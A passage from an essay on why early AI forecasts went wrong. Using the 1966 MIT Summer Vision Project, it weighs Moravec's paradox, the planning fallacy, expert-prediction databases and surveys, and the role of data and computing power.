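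He attributed the difference to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement have had about a billion years to develop, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent addition. People see so well that they don't notice the work involved. A programmer who asks himself how he recognises a cube will think of only a few steps, because his brain does the rest unconsciously. Minsky wrote in 1980 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

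This fits some of what went wrong at MIT. People see the edge between two white faces of a cube without effort, but the group's programs often missed it.

Moravec later estimated how much work the eye does. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he reckoned that a computer would need about 1,000 million instructions a second to match the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that first processes an image. A computer memory with a cycle of 2.5 microseconds, a normal speed for the mid-1960s, allows about 0.4 million fetches a second. A program usually has to fetch each instruction from memory, so the shortfall is at least:

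1,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 2,500

Such a computer would need more than 40 minutes to do one second of the retina's work, which doesn't include recognising anything. The comparison is a little unfair to Papert, because Moravec's figure assumes ten images a second and Papert's scenes didn't move. One still image would take about four minutes.

The paradox has problems as a general explanation for bad forecasts, though, because it explains why vision took longer than chess but not why experts were too optimistic about chess as well. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

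It is also hard to know in advance which tasks will be easy for machines and which will be hard. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. In 2021 Mitchell listed translation among the tasks that had turned out relatively easy for machines. In the same passage she listed conversation among the hardest, but chatbots became good at it within a few years.

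Not every expert made this mistake. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who said in 1961 that some things were "unusually difficult and cumbersome" for computers. Shannon's first example was pattern recognition.

### The planning fallacy

The other candidate is the *planning fallacy*, which isn't specific to vision. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term in the 1970s for a common forecasting error. People estimate how long a project will take from its own details and neglect how long similar projects took. They may expect theirs to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late.

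Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. When asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted 48.6 days on average, about a week less than they took.

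Papert's memo looks like this kind of forecast. He divided the job into ten parts, assigned people to them and set goals for each month, without mentioning how long any earlier project had taken. But he had very little earlier work to cite. Roberts's thesis was three years old, and nobody in the group had ever built a general vision system, whereas the students had written many essays and could have remembered how those went.

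The errors also differ in size. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. If we date computers' ability to name everyday objects to the 2012 ImageNet result, Papert's last goal took 46 years instead of 55 days, or about 300 times as long. That error came mostly from not knowing what the problem involved, rather than from ordinary overconfidence about a schedule.

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes predictions that assume AI will come from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from those that assume it needs new insights. People can forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly late. Nobody knows how to forecast an insight. Minsky was treating vision as grind when he called it an engineering problem in 1966, but by 1970 he and Papert seemed much less sure.

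The project's goals are easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. *AI prediction case study 1*, on the 1956 conference where AI got its name, recommends judging old predictions only by what people knew at the time. By that standard the July goals were reasonable, since the robot could already find a cube and Guzman's program could pick out bricks in a drawing. The August goals, however, were a guess about something nobody had tried.

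The planning fallacy better explains the group's later forecasts. By 1973 Minsky and Papert had seven years of their own delays to learn from, but they still expected to reach each new milestone within three years.

If the main error in 1966 was that researchers didn't understand the problem, the third premise is true only of problems that researchers don't yet understand. Human-level AI may be one of those problems. But people disagree about whether it needs new insights or mainly more work on existing methods, and the Summer Vision Project can't settle that.

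### One failure and the wider record

People remember the summer project because it went badly. A forecaster who wants a base rate needs a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases that includes the successes, and one famous failure is not enough. A forecaster also can't get a single correction factor from the project. If forecasts of AI run over by a factor of 300, a forecast of five years becomes 1,500 years, yet in the same project, John White's programs for describing outlines arrived only about two months after the July goal.

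The period produced many other overconfident forecasts, but those are also famous because they failed, so they don't show how accurate forecasts usually were. A systematic collection of forecasts would be better evidence, and a few people have tried to make one.

Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found a cluster of predictions that put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. They also expected poor forecasts on theoretical grounds, because experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone predicting human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

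Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Some people, including Brooks and Moravec, appeared in both groups.

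Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. This time the groups differed:

| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10–25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

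Sparse data suggest that people who choose to work on general AI are more optimistic than other AI researchers. This is a reason to consider who is making a forecast, and it holds regardless of what happened in 1966.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found a similar pattern. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only predictions of early dates could have failed by 2012. The comparison therefore left out any old forecast of a later date, such as 2050.

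A survey avoids some of these problems because it includes people who would never have published a forecast. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. No such computer existed in 2022, so about six in ten were too early. This gives some support for discounting AI forecasts. But the typical answer was far more cautious than the forecasts people now quote, and a large minority were not too early.

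A writer for the blog Cold Takes searched widely for track records of long-range forecasts and found little, mainly because old forecasts are hard to judge. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone using an AI timeline should greatly increase its uncertainty. This differs from moving the date later, which the fourth premise requires, because a wider range also includes earlier dates.

### Forecasts that were too slow

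Some forecasts have instead overestimated how long a task would take. In the xkcd comic that helped to spread the story about Minsky, a programmer asks for a research team and five years to make an app that can tell whether a photograph shows a bird. The comic appeared in September 2014, and in October the photo-sharing site Flickr released *Park or Bird*, which could do this.

The comic was a joke, and Flickr's few weeks of work could draw on years of earlier advances in neural networks. The comic's five-year estimate would have been about right in 2007, five years before the ImageNet result. By 2014 it was out of date, but many readers evidently still found it believable.

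Experts have made similar errors in surveys. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates from a 2016 survey in which AI researchers estimated when AI would manage particular tasks. They expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, by 2051, and to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal by 2066. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Although that is a different contest, 2051 now looks far too late for the Putnam. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, which was too early.

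These two errors fit Moravec's paradox. The researchers overestimated the difficulty of mathematics and underestimated the difficulty of handling a shirt. If that is the general pattern, the right correction depends on the task, and lengthening every short timeline would have made the mathematics forecast even worse.

AI can also make rapid progress on tasks that people find easy. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored only about 5 percent. That December, the company's o3 model scored 75.7 percent. The test is far narrower than vision, and the example doesn't test anyone's forecast. But most of the large gap between people and the leading models closed within a year, so the size of such a gap is a poor guide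 to how long it will last.

Brooks has similarly conceded that two older forecasts he had cited as having aged badly came true after another 37 years. He attributed this to the familiar habit of overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run.

### Data and computing power

Another explanation for the long wait depends less on the difficulty of vision than on the resources researchers had. Mitchell points out that multilayered neural networks had existed since the 1970s. They began to solve problems like image recognition only around 2010, when researchers had huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

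According to SuperSummary's account of her book, Yann LeCun built networks in the 1980s and 1990s that could read handwritten digits, but they did not extend to broader vision problems. An earlier recognition contest used only 20 categories of object. ImageNet had 1,000, with more than a million labelled images for the 2012 winner to learn from.

Nobody could have trained a network on a million photographs in 1966. A computer of that period would have taken four minutes per image to do just the retina's share of the work, or about eight years for the full set, and a network has to go through its training images many times. There was also no collection of a million digital photographs to use.

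Minsky does not seem to have thought that computing power was the obstacle. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, he bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" At the same event, Shannon suggested that pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single one had a simple job. The neural networks that eventually worked roughly fit this description.

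If computer vision mainly lacked data and computing power, the 46 years were the time it took to get them, and are a poor guide to how long a new problem will take when both are plentiful. Moravec reasoned partly in this way. Muehlhauser's collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and two are Moravec's. He based them on trends in computing power, so he evidently didn't think the paradox named after him ruled out forecasting a date.

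This explanation can also make forecasters overconfident. Armstrong and Sotala warn that an argument from computing power works only if the problem needs no new insight, and that many forecasters fail to address this condition. Even in vision, progress came partly from better training methods. Data is also scarcer for some tasks than for others. The web happened to accumulate many photographs but few records of how a robot's fingers should move to fold a shirt.
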